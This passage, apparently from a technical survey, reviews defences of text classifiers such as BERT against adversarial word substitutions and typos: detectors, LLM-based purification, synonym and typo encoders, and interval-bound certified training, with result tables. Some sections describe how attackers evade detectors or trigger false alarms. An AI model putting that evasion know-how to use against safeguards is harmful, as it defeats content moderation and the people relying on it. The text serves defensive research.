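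Estimating a 768-dimensional cluster directly is unreliable because many features are nearly redundant and a few outliers distort the result. Yoo and colleagues therefore reduce the features to 100 dimensions and estimate the cluster from its most compact part. The procedure needs only clean training texts, whereas FGWS needs some attacked texts to set its threshold.

Yoo and colleagues compared the two detectors with the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%. The table gives the percentage of attacked texts each detector caught, with BERT as the classifier. BAE takes its substitute words from BERT, and adjusted TextFooler must stay closer to the original meaning than the standard version.

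| Attack | IMDB, FGWS | IMDB, RDE | SST-2, FGWS | SST-2, RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.6 | 96.6 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| PWWS | 88.2 | 87.8 | 79.9 | 54.3 |
| BAE | 62.1 | 93.8 | 34.7 | 48.0 |
| Adjusted TextFooler | 72.6 | 98.8 | – | – |

FGWS looks for rare words, so it predictably does worse when the substitutes are less conspicuous. RDE does not have this problem on IMDB, but it misses about half of the short reviews altered by BAE or PWWS. Across many possible thresholds, RDE was the better detector in 29 of 30 combinations of data, attack and classifier.

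### Acting on a flag: ADFAR

Detection alone does not give the correct label, so someone has to decide what to do with a flagged text. Yoo and colleagues favour discarding it in some applications. For example, a company that analyses reviews to learn what customers think has no use for an attacker's review, even if it is labelled correctly.

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) presents ADFAR, which adds a second output to BERT that predicts whether a text has been altered. A text predicted to be unaltered keeps its first label. Otherwise, ADFAR replaces 30% of the words with randomly chosen synonyms, starting with rare words and preferring common substitutes, and BERT classifies the text again.

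Training starts with TextFooler, which generates altered copies of the training texts. The detector learns to tell these copies from the originals. The classifier learns from both and from randomised versions of both, so that it gets used to the substitutions it will meet later. Bao and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured accuracy in per cent on MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews, and on SST-2:

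| BERT with | MR, clean | MR, under TextFooler | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2 | 16.9 | 93.1 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 | 34.6 | 92.6 | 48.8 |
| Plus randomising every text | 85.0 | 72.8 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| Plus detection, randomising only flagged texts | 86.6 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 |

Most of the robustness comes from randomisation. Adding the detector lowers accuracy under attack by 7 to 9 points, because altered texts that it misses are no longer randomised, but it raises clean accuracy by nearly 2 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Bao and colleagues argue that a defender who does not know whether anyone will attack should not give up clean accuracy.

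As with overconfident models, some of the gain under attack may come from misleading the attacker's search, because random substitutions make TextFooler's score comparisons noisy. Bao and colleagues chose the 30% rate partly to "perplex the heuristic attack mechanism". An attacker who averaged several model outputs for each candidate might get a clearer signal, so these figures could overstate ADFAR's robustness. ADFAR still holds up against attacks it was not trained on, with 74.2% accuracy on MR under PWWS and 70.4% under Genetic.

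### How the methods cross category lines

Goyal and colleagues list ADFAR and RDE under perturbation identification but not correction, and the semi-character corrector under both. The identification label fits RDE. It fits ADFAR less well, because ADFAR also rewrites the texts it flags, although the rewriting is not meant to recover the original words. The semi-character corrector predicts every word in a text, including unaltered ones, and never classifies the text as adversarial or not.

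FGWS corrects the text first and then uses the effect of the correction to detect the attack, which is the reverse of the order that the category's name suggests. A developer could use either the detection flag or the corrected text on its own.

These defences also overlap with adversarial training. ADFAR trains its classifier on TextFooler's output, which is adversarial data augmentation under every definition in use. Pruthi and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and apply augmentation to the corrector, which they train on synthetic misspellings. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of methods for handling spelling errors, treats adversarial training as a way of augmenting data. Like other models trained on augmented data, a corrector trained on artificial errors may do worse on kinds of error that its training left out, such as a changed first letter.

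### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 10% is a bigger problem when fewer texts are adversarial. Half the test texts are adversarial, but on most websites the share will be much smaller. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 submitted comments are adversarial and that FGWS performs as it did against PWWS on IMDB. It would catch 76 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 921 of the other 9,900. Only one alarm in thirteen would be right, and the $F_1$ score would fall from 82.3% to about 14%.

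Yoo and colleagues observed the same effect in a milder form. With adjusted TextFooler on IMDB, the $F_1$ score of RDE fell from 95.0% to 73.7% when only about one text in ten was adversarial. They add that real traffic also contains failed attacks, some almost identical to clean texts. Including these made the subtler attacks much harder to detect.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. If the site discards flagged comments, 921 people lose theirs. If moderators check them, they read about twelve honest comments for every attack they find. In ADFAR, a false alarm only leads to another classification, which is often correct. Its detector had a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 90.1% on a balanced sample of MR reviews. It must therefore have flagged about 9% of the clean reviews, but clean accuracy did not fall.

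*The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) describes a detector with a lower false-alarm rate. It is trained together with the classifier, flags about 2% of natural texts, and passes flagged texts on for repair. At that rate, the 9,900 honest comments would still produce about 198 false alarms, roughly twice the number of attacks.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the results so far come from tests in which the attacker tries to fool only the classifier. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021), which introduces a detector based on voting, also tests an attacker who can query the detector. FGWS did poorly in that test, possibly because the attacker can avoid rare words and use only common substitutes. Mozes and colleagues had already raised this possibility. In preliminary experiments, they allowed only substitutes about as frequent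 as the original words, and the attacks became much weaker because there were fewer candidates. So an attacker can probably get round FGWS, but will succeed on fewer texts.

RDE has a different weakness, which is that it relies on altered texts lying near the decision boundary. To test this, Yoo and colleagues continued the attack until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, the longer attack lowered RDE's AUC from 97.7% to 94.7%. FGWS's AUC rose from 87.1% to 87.9%, probably because the longer attack replaces more words. Briefly fine-tuning BERT on 80 adversarial examples from the original attack raised RDE's AUC to 95.6%.

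This attacker knows how the detector works but not its parameters. Yoo and colleagues found that an attacker with full access can evade RDE by repeatedly attacking the density score itself. The resulting texts have more grammatical errors and drift further from the original meaning, so a human reader or a detector that does not use BERT's features may still catch them. Combining detectors with different weak points seems sensible, although an attacker who can query the combination could try to evade all of them at once.

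An attacker can also try to cause false alarms. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, showed that small additions to a text can make detectors, including FGWS, report an attack while the classifier still labels the text correctly. Moderators who keep receiving such alarms waste time on them and may stop trusting the detector.

### Detection and purification in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still mostly alter the text a little and measure how the model responds. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) hides the words that matter most to the classifier and measures how far the text's embedding moves. The embeddings of adversarial texts moved about twice as far as those of ordinary texts. The detector was more than 85% accurate across three datasets, three attacks and two models, and it performed nearly as well when it hid only five words. Its ranking of important words located substituted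 words well but was less useful for misspellings, which again suggests that one detector will not catch both.

Other recent work uses language models to find words that look out of place. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines gradients from the classifier with a model that fills in missing words, and *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a model trained to detect replaced words.

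Purifiers such as DiffuseDef clean every input without first checking whether it was altered. DiffuseDef works on the classifier's internal representation of the text and combines several cleaned versions before the final layer assigns a label. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* credits it with state-of-the-art accuracy under common attacks and recommends it as the main defence for testing new diffusion-based text attacks.

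A large language model can also clean the text. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner to inspect each text for suspicious characters, words and sentence structures, rewrite it and explain the changes. The attacked classifier was GPT-3.5-turbo. Across three tasks with short texts, the defence reduced the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturned from 37.3% to 24.2% on average. On SST-2 the share fell from 56.0% to 40.9%, so many attacks still succeeded. Filters for prompts to large language models use similar rewriting for other purposes.

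One of Guan and colleagues' successful examples shows how a correction can go wrong. A mostly favourable review complains about the film's ending and then concludes, "except for that, I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner judged "hate" to be an attacker's substitution and replaced it with "love". It was probably right, given the rest of the review. But a person reading the altered version might well call it negative, in which case it is not an adversarial example. And if a reviewer really had written "hate", the correction would reverse their opinion. The attack success rate does not capture these errors because it counts only texts that an attacker has altered.

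## Mapping variants of a word to one code: SEM and RobEn

A spelling corrector has to guess which word the writer meant, and a wrong guess can reverse the meaning of a text. An encoder avoids guessing by giving all variants of a word the same code before the classifier reads them. If "film", "movie" and "picture" all become "film", an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for another. If $\alpha$ is the encoder and $g$ the classifier, the prediction for a text $x$ is $g(\alpha(x))$. When $\alpha(x') = \alpha(x)$ for every $x'$ in the perturbation set $B(x)$, every text in the set gets the same prediction as $x$, whatever $g$ is. The classifier can therefore have a standard architecture and be trained in the ordinary way on encoded texts, without adversarial examples.

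Choosing which words to merge is hard because merging too few leaves the attacker with useful substitutions, while merging too many erases differences that the classifier needs.

### SEM: one code per group of synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, introduced the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM). It finds synonyms with counter-fitted GloVe embeddings, which are standard word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A word's synonyms are its ten nearest neighbours, or fewer if some of the ten are more than 0.5 away. The algorithm then builds a dictionary of codes:

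1. Sort all words from the most to the least frequent.
2. Take the next word that has no code and look up its synonyms.
3. If any of them already have codes, give the word the code of the nearest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
4. Pass this code on to all of the word's synonyms that have none.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every word has a code.

Suppose embeddings had only one number, with "film" at 0, "movie" at 0.4, "picture" at 0.8 and "photo" at 1.2, and the words became rarer in that order. "Film" becomes its own code, which spreads to "movie", then from "movie" to "picture" and from "picture" to "photo". The classifier can no longer distinguish "film" from "photo", although they are 1.2 apart, more than twice the limit for synonyms.

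SEM doesn't guarantee that all synonyms share a code. If "photo" were more frequent than "picture", SEM would find no synonym of "photo" with a code, so it would make "photo" its own code and assign that code to "picture" as well. "Movie" and "picture" would then have different codes despite being only 0.4 apart, so an attacker who swapped them would change the classifier's input.

Wang and colleagues found that SEM gave poor robustness when it encoded words in a random order, though still better than adversarial training. Sorting the words by frequency improved robustness considerably. Most of the benefit came from sorting the most common words, with the top 5,000 being enough for convolutional and recurrent networks and the top 400 for BERT.

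### How well SEM holds up

The table shows percentage accuracy on IMDB film reviews, on clean text and under PWWS. "Adversarial" means the training data included PWWS examples amounting to 10% of the original set, which is a fairly weak version of adversarial training.

| Training | CNN, clean | CNN, PWWS | LSTM, clean | LSTM, PWWS | BERT, clean | BERT, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 4.4 | 87.3 | 2.2 | 92.3 | 40.7 |
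| Adversarial | 89.1 | 5.3 | 89.6 | 3.6 | 92.5 | 52.2 |
| Interval bound propagation | 78.6 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 70.0 | – | – |
| SEM | 86.8 | 71.1 | 86.8 | 77.3 | 89.5 | 89.3 |

SEM is about as robust as interval bound propagation on the convolutional network (CNN) and more robust on the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. It also loses much less clean accuracy. Across three datasets and four models, its clean accuracy was 0.5 to 2.8 points below that of ordinary training.

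SEM also helps against texts that an attacker prepared on a different model. On news stories, PWWS texts made to fool an undefended CNN lowered an undefended LSTM's accuracy to 70.5%, while an LSTM with SEM scored 90.5%.

These attacks used only 200 texts per model and dataset, so a difference of a few points means little. Yang, Wang and He (2022), who had all worked on the original SEM paper, attacked SEM again with 1,000 texts per dataset in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* and got lower figures. Under PWWS on IMDB, SEM scored 62.2% with a CNN and 61.9% with an LSTM, whereas ASCC scored about 74% with both. The LSTM's drop of 15 points is too large to be explained by the small original sample. The new experiments used at most eight synonyms per word instead of ten, which may explain part of the drop, since SEM had also done worse with shorter lists in the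 original tests.

Yang and colleagues propose a softer version of the same idea, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML). During training, it pulls each word's embedding towards those of its synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen words. Synonyms end up with similar but not identical embeddings, so the classifier can still distinguish them. FTML scored 81.1% under PWWS with the CNN and 79.0% with the LSTM, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than SEM's.

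### RobEn: clusters of words that share typos

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, applied the idea to misspellings in a framework called RobEn. Their attacker may make one typo in every word but must again leave the first and last characters fixed. The typos are of the same kinds that Pruthi and colleagues allowed, except that any letter can replace another. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants, and short film reviews from SST-2 average $10^{97}$. If the attacker could alter only two words, as in the tests of the spelling corrector, the average would be about 5 million.

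RobEn's encoder covers 100,000 common English words. It links two words if the same misspelling could come from either. For example, "aut" could be "at" with an added letter or "aunt" with one missing. If "at" and "aunt" have different codes, "aut" can match only one of them, so an attacker can change the other's code by misspelling it as "aut". The simplest version of RobEn therefore gives the same code to all words in a group connected directly or indirectly by these links, which Jones and colleagues call a connected component.

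A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could come from, so "aet" becomes "at" rather than "abet". A string that matches no known word or typo gets a special marker. Each cluster's code is its most frequent word, so BERT can process encoded text as a sequence of ordinary words.

### Stability and fidelity

Connected components can grow very large, because a chain of shared typos may join words that have little in common. The second version of RobEn balances two quantities. Stability is high when an attacker can reach few codes from each word:

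$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\big|B_\pi(w_i)\big|.$$

Here $C$ is the clustering, $\rho(w_i)$ is the relative frequency of word $w_i$, and $B_\pi(w_i)$ is the set of codes that the word and its typos can receive. Fidelity is high when words with different meanings keep different codes. Since the right distinctions depend on the task, Jones and colleagues use a general measure that penalises any merger of frequent words:

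$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\big\|v_i - \mu_{c(i)}\big\|^2.$$

The vector $v_i$ has a 1 in the position of word $w_i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors in the word's cluster. A rare word can join a frequent one with little loss, because a model trained on the shared code will mostly treat that code as the frequent word.

The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster. It repeatedly makes the merger that most increases

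$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

and stops when no merger would increase it further. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, the value that gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2's development data.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "at", "about" and "abet", with frequencies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. "Abet" shares the typo "aet" with "at" and "abot" with "about", but "at" and "about" share no typos. If all three words have separate codes, an attacker can reach three codes from "abet" and only one from each of the other words, so the stability is $-(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) = -1.2$.

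| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate words | −1.2 | 0 | −0.840 |
| "at" with "abet"; "about" alone | −1.1 | −0.17 | −0.820 |
| "about" with "abet"; "at" alone | −1.1 | −0.16 | −0.818 |
| All three together | −1.0 | −0.58 | −0.874 |

The algorithm merges "about" with "abet" and then stops, because putting both frequent words in one cluster would reduce fidelity too much. An attacker can still move "abet" between two codes, but this rarely matters because the word is uncommon.

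### An exact check of every allowed typo

The classifier sees only codes, so a defender can check codes instead of texts. Suppose a sentence has three words, and the allowed typos can map each word to at most two codes. Then at most $2^3 = 8$ encoded sentences cover every allowed combination of typos, even if there are millions of misspelt sentences. If the classifier labels all of these encoded sentences correctly, the defender has a certificate for the original sentence.

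A failed check proves that an adversarial example exists. The attacker can choose the typo in each word independently, so each of the eight combinations of reachable codes comes from some misspelt sentence the attacker can write, including any combination the classifier gets wrong. The check therefore gives the exact robust accuracy, not just a lower bound.

With the balanced clusters, 66% of the SST-2 reviews and 25% of the texts in RTE, the textual-entailment task, had only one possible encoding, so a single prediction was enough to check each one. In both datasets, most texts had fewer than nine encodings. Jones and colleagues counted texts with more than 10,000 encodings as failures without checking them, but these made up only 0.009% of the test data.

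The number of encodings can still grow quickly with the length of the text. Fourteen words with two codes each give 16,384 combinations, which is over that limit. The GLUE texts in these experiments are mostly short, and full-length IMDB reviews might be harder to check.

Jones and colleagues say their framework extends easily to synonyms. In principle, someone could certify SEM's predictions by listing the codes of each word's permitted substitutes and checking every combination, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy under attack, so the evidence for SEM is empirical.

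### Robustness and its cost on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six GLUE tasks with BERT as the classifier. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The attack is a simple search that tries a few typos per word and keeps the five most promising texts at each step.

| Defence | Clean | Under the simple attack | Against all allowed typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
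| Data augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 | – |
| Spelling corrector with neutral back-off | 78.2 | 35.3 | – |
| RobEn, connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| RobEn, balanced clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

In the main comparison, RobEn scores 71.3% and the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues scores 35.3%. The corrector was tested more leniently, because its figure is accuracy under one weak attack, while RobEn's is robust accuracy. Even on the easier task it was designed for, the corrector kept 75.0% accuracy on SST-2 after one typo, while RobEn kept 80.7% with a possible typo in every word.

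Average clean accuracy is 10.1 points lower than ordinary BERT's, and results vary widely between tasks. On MNLI, another textual-entailment task, clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. On RTE, robust accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Distinguishing closely related sentences probably depends more on individual words than judging the tone of a review does.

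On SST-2, the corrector scored 89.6% on clean text and 53.2% under the simple attack, while RobEn scored 83.1% and 82.1%. By these figures, RobEn gives more correct answers overall only if attackers write more than about 18% of the texts. Below that share, a defender might still prefer RobEn if a missed attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Merging variants lowers accuracy less when fewer words share them. Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who may only rearrange a word's inner letters, in any order. Their encoder treats all such variants of a word as identical, as the semi-character corrector does, so every rearrangement of a text has the same encoding. Average accuracy was 81.4% both on clean text and against every possible rearrangement. Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under a simple attack of this kind.

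### What merging can lose

RobEn merges words by spelling, whether or not they share a meaning. SEM is supposed to merge only synonyms, but neighbouring embeddings don't reliably indicate synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists thirty candidate substitutes for "sets" from counter-fitted GloVe embeddings, including "betting", "gambling", "toys" and "games". SEM's limits on the number and distance of neighbours would exclude some of these, but a chain of neighbours can still give distant words the same code, as it did with "film" and "photo".

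To test whether such mergers matter, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news stories with arbitrary words. The accuracy of an ordinary CNN fell by only 2.4%, and they concluded that classifiers tolerate this kind of interference. The test is not very convincing, because a news story usually contains many words that reveal its topic, and random replacement leaves most of them unchanged. SEM, by contrast, makes the same merger in every text, so it could remove a distinction that a classifier relies on. SEM's small loss of clean accuracy is better evidence that it does little harm in the tasks that Wang and colleagues tested.

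### Variants outside the assumed set

RobEn's certificate covers only the typos that its designers allowed. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that ignore those restrictions. An earlier character-level attack had succeeded on 0.96% of texts against a model defended with RobEn. Relaxing one restriction raised the success rate to as much as 98.09%.

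Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider the restrictions unrealistic, partly because they forbid adding or removing spaces. TextBugger already inserts spaces, and a reader will easily understand "miser able". RobEn's encoder, however, treats it as two words, and neither necessarily gets the same code as "miserable". The 71.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well RobEn would do against an attacker who can add or remove spaces.

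Enlarging the perturbation set would lower accuracy. If the first letter could also change, "cat", "hat" and "bat" would all be typos of one another. The encoder would have to give them the same code or let the attacker reach several codes from each word.

SEM has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues took the synonyms for all methods in their experiments from the same counter-fitted embeddings, so their results don't show how well SEM would withstand an attacker with a different thesaurus. SEM also has no code for a misspelling missing from its dictionary, and RobEn, as tested, doesn't handle synonyms.

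### Two similar methods in different categories

Goyal and colleagues list SEM under perturbation identification and write that its encoder identifies synonym substitutions. But SEM changes "movie" to "film" whether an attacker or the original author wrote "movie", and it never flags a text, so it doesn't identify anything in the usual sense. It is closer to correction, but their table doesn't mark it as such. Even so, a corrector tries to restore the original word, while SEM may replace it. They also list FTML under perturbation identification, though it changes only how the model learns its embeddings.

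An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), likewise reports that SEM "checks for perturbations", and it places the method under "topic specific defense techniques". It also describes the encoder as a network, but the encoder is a fixed dictionary.

Goyal and colleagues put RobEn in their miscellaneous category, even though they describe it as a framework that "guarantees robustness". This may be because they define certification as training a model to provide an upper bound on its worst-case loss, and RobEn uses ordinary training and calculates no such bound. But their certification category also includes randomised smoothing, which doesn't fit that definition either. RobEn can prove that no allowed typo changes a prediction, so it belongs there at least as clearly.

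Yang and colleagues classify SEM as "input transformation", a category for defences that remove perturbations from the input before the model reads it. RobEn would fit there too. The label describes how both methods work, but readers also need to know that, of the two, only RobEn's tests came with proofs.

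## Certified training: interval bound propagation

RobEn can certify its predictions because the typos of a word can produce only a few codes. Jia and colleagues considered a similar approach for synonyms, which would merge each word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have fallen into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore kept the words distinct and bounded how far the allowed substitutions could move the model's output. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), comes from image recognition. It encloses each word's substitutes in a box and passes the box through the network layer by layer, which produces a range containing the output for every allowed text. The defender then trains the network on the worst end of that range.

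### From substitutes to a box

For each coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $x_i$, IBP records the smallest and largest value among the allowed substitutes, which include the word itself:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} v(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} v(w)_j .$$

Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1) and its only substitute is at (−1, 0). The box runs from −1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second.

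A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights $a$ and adds a bias $b$. Its output over the box is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The simplest way to compute this is from the centre of the box and its half-widths:

$$\mu = a \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = |a| \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(u - \ell), \qquad \text{output} \in [\mu - r,\; \mu + r].$$

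With weights (2, −3) and a bias of 1, the centre (0.5, 0.5) gives $\mu = 1 - 1.5 + 1 = 0.5$. The half-widths, 1.5 and 0.5, give $r = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5$, so the interval is −4 to 5. For the two actual words, the layer outputs 2 and −1.

Other operations need their own rules. For an activation function that never decreases as its input grows, such as ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so −4 to 5 becomes 0 to 5. For a product of two varying quantities, IBP multiplies each limit of one by each limit of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. Jia and colleagues derived this product rule and one for softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. These rules allow IBP to handle LSTMs and attention layers, which weigh words against one another.

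The last layer gives an interval for the score. If the worst score in that interval still gives the correct label, no allowed combination of substitutes can change the prediction, so the text is certified.

### Why the bounds are loose

In the example, the output lies between −1 and 2 for any input on the line between the two words. Interval bound propagation gives an interval from −4 to 5, which is three times as wide. The upper end comes from the corner (2, 0) and the lower end from (−1, 1), and neither corner is a word. In the two words, a high first coordinate always comes with a high second coordinate, but the box allows every combination. The next layer starts from this wider interval and usually widens it further.

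IBP can fail to certify a safe network because its bounds are too loose. Suppose that the output is the final score, that positive scores mean a positive review, and that the bias is 3 instead of 1. The two words then score 4 and 1, so the network labels a positive review correctly with either. But the interval is −2 to 7, so IBP cannot certify the prediction. A second network with weights (1, 0) and a bias of 2 gives the same scores, but its interval is exactly 1 to 4, so IBP certifies it. Ordinary training favours neither network, because they behave identically on real words. To get the second one, the defender has to include the interval's width in the training loss.

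Training can also make the boxes fit better. Jia and colleagues add a learned layer that transforms each word's vector before IBP draws the box. In the example, applying the original layer (with a bias of 1) to each word separately gives 2 and −1, so the interval around these outputs is exactly −1 to 2. This works only before the network combines information from several words. On the IMDB development data, a convolutional network (CNN) reached 72.5% certified accuracy when the box was drawn after the added layer. No CNN exceeded 52.2% without the layer or with the box drawn before it.

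### Training on the worst end

For a text $x$ with label $y$, let $u^{\text{final}}$ be the loss at the worst end of the final interval. Certified training minimises a mixture of this bound and the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} (1-\kappa)\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}(x, y, \theta).$$

The weight $\kappa$ was 0.8 in the IMDB experiments. The standard logistic loss for a positive review with score $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Both example networks give the original word a score of 4, so their ordinary loss is 0.02. The first network's lower bound on the score is −2, which gives a loss bound of 2.13, and the second's is 1, which gives 0.31. The mixed losses are 1.71 and 0.25, so training favours the second network.

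At the start of training, the full boxes produce such wide intervals that the bound is hard to reduce. Jia and colleagues therefore shrink each box towards the original word by a factor $\epsilon$. For the CNN, they raise $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 over the first 40 passes through the data, and raise $\kappa$ from zero over the same period. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the example box runs from 0.5 to 2 and from 0.5 to 1. The layer with a bias of 1 then gives an interval of −1 to 3.5, half as wide as before.

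The benefit of the gradual schedule is less clear than their summary suggests. Using full boxes from the start, while still raising $\kappa$ gradually, lowered the CNN's certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% and the LSTM's from 62.5% to 43.7%. But when $\kappa$ also started at its full value, the LSTM scored 62.0%, almost the same as when both were raised gradually. All three types of network did best when the boxes grew gradually and $\kappa$ stayed constant.

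### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues tested the method on IMDB reviews and on SNLI's sentence pairs, where the attacker could change only the second sentence. The bag-of-words model averages or sums the word vectors and ignores word order. Decomposable attention compares the words of the two sentences. The attack was Genetic. Augmentation added four random variants of each training text. All figures are percentages.

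| Network and data | Ordinary training, under attack | Augmentation, under attack | IBP training, under attack | IBP training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, IMDB | 9.6 | 34.6 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| CNN, IMDB | 7.9 | 35.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 6.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Bag of words, SNLI | 40.5 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| Decomposable attention, SNLI | 40.3 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

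On IMDB, IBP training achieves roughly twice the accuracy of augmentation under attack. On SNLI it is only 3 to 6.5 points better, probably because a single short sentence has far fewer variants. Without IBP training, certified accuracy never exceeds 8%, which fits the argument that a network has to be trained to suit the bounds.

The LSTM does worst on IMDB, where the intervals pass through hundreds of steps and can widen at each one. Certifying long-range memory is still possible. In an artificial task with sequences of at most ten words, an LSTM trained with IBP reached 100% certified accuracy at judging whether the first and last words were the same, even though the attacker could replace every word in between.

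Training with interval bound propagation lowers accuracy on clean text. The CNN lost eight points on IMDB, and the bag-of-words model fell from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The robust CNN reached only 86% even on its training texts, so overfitting does not explain the loss. Making it deeper or wider didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might.

The robust CNN's remaining errors also differ from the ordinary CNN's. The attack usually fooled the robust CNN by changing a couple of words, and the model had been more than 70% confident in the correct label in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN. One of its errors came from changing "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than", which turned the prediction from negative to positive.

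Two details of the experiment limit what the certificates cover. During training the boxes contained all of a word's neighbours, but in the test the attacker could use only those that a language model found plausible in context. An attacker willing to write awkward sentences could therefore make substitutions that the certificate doesn't cover. The model might also score well by relying on words that the attacker cannot change. To reduce this risk, Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, since these had no substitutes. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no neighbours either, so training presumably still rewards relying on unchangeable words to some extent.

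### A limit on the number of changes: the simplex

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word, whereas Huang and colleagues allow changes to only a few characters or words. A box can give a loose bound under this limit because it lets every character or word vary independently. Suppose a text has 100 characters, each with an embedding of 0 that one typo can raise to 1. If the attacker may make only one typo, the sum of the embeddings is at most 1. A box around all the permitted texts also includes the text with 100 typos, so its bound on the sum is 100.

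A simplex avoids this. Its corners are the original text $x_0$ and all the texts $p_m$ that differ from it by one change, and it contains only the weighted averages of these corners. In the example, the sum is then at most 1, as it should be. For up to $\delta$ changes, Huang and colleagues move each corner $\delta$ times as far from the original:

$$z_m = x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0).$$

A text with $\delta$ changes at different positions is the average of the $\delta$ corresponding corners, so the simplex contains it. For example, with two characters and two typos, the corners are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their midpoint is (1, 1), the text with both typos. The corners match no text when $\delta$ is greater than 1, so this region is also somewhat too large.

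The method passes every corner of the simplex through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value of each output. It uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers. To compute a worst-case loss, it gives the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. Training starts with all the weight on the ordinary loss and gradually moves three quarters of it to the worst-case loss.

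Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks and checked every permitted variant of each text, so the table gives exact robust accuracy rather than a bound. The attacker could make three changes to SST's short film reviews and two to the news texts. The last row gives the largest number of variants for any one text.

| Training | Reviews, typos: clean / robust | Reviews, synonyms: clean / robust | News, typos: clean / robust |
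|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 / 10.3 | 84.8 / 69.8 | 89.5 / 65.1 |
| Augmentation | 79.8 / 13.7 | 85.4 / 71.6 | 88.4 / 72.0 |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 79.0 / 25.8 | 85.0 / 74.6 | 90.5 / 81.6 |
| IBP | 74.2 / 73.1 | 81.7 / 76.5 | 87.6 / 87.1 |
| Most variants of one text | 1,436,026 | 5,136 | 260,282 |

IBP's advantage over adversarial training depends heavily on the size of the perturbation set. With typos in film reviews, IBP is 47 points more robust. With synonyms, it is only 1.9 points more robust and scores 3.3 points lower on clean text. IBP is most useful where testing every variant would take too long, because it needs only two passes through the network per text, however many variants there are.

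Some of the looseness comes from ordinary embeddings, where substitutes can lie far apart and make the simplex large. Huang and colleagues repeated the synonym tests with counter-fitted embeddings, which bring synonyms closer together. IBP could then verify up to 33.2% more examples, even for a network with ordinary training, though clean accuracy fell slightly.

### Searching for the worst case and bounding it

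Adversarial training and certified training both pursue the robust objective, but they approach the worst case from opposite sides. If $x_{\text{found}}$ is the variant that an adversarial search finds, the true worst loss lies between the two estimates:

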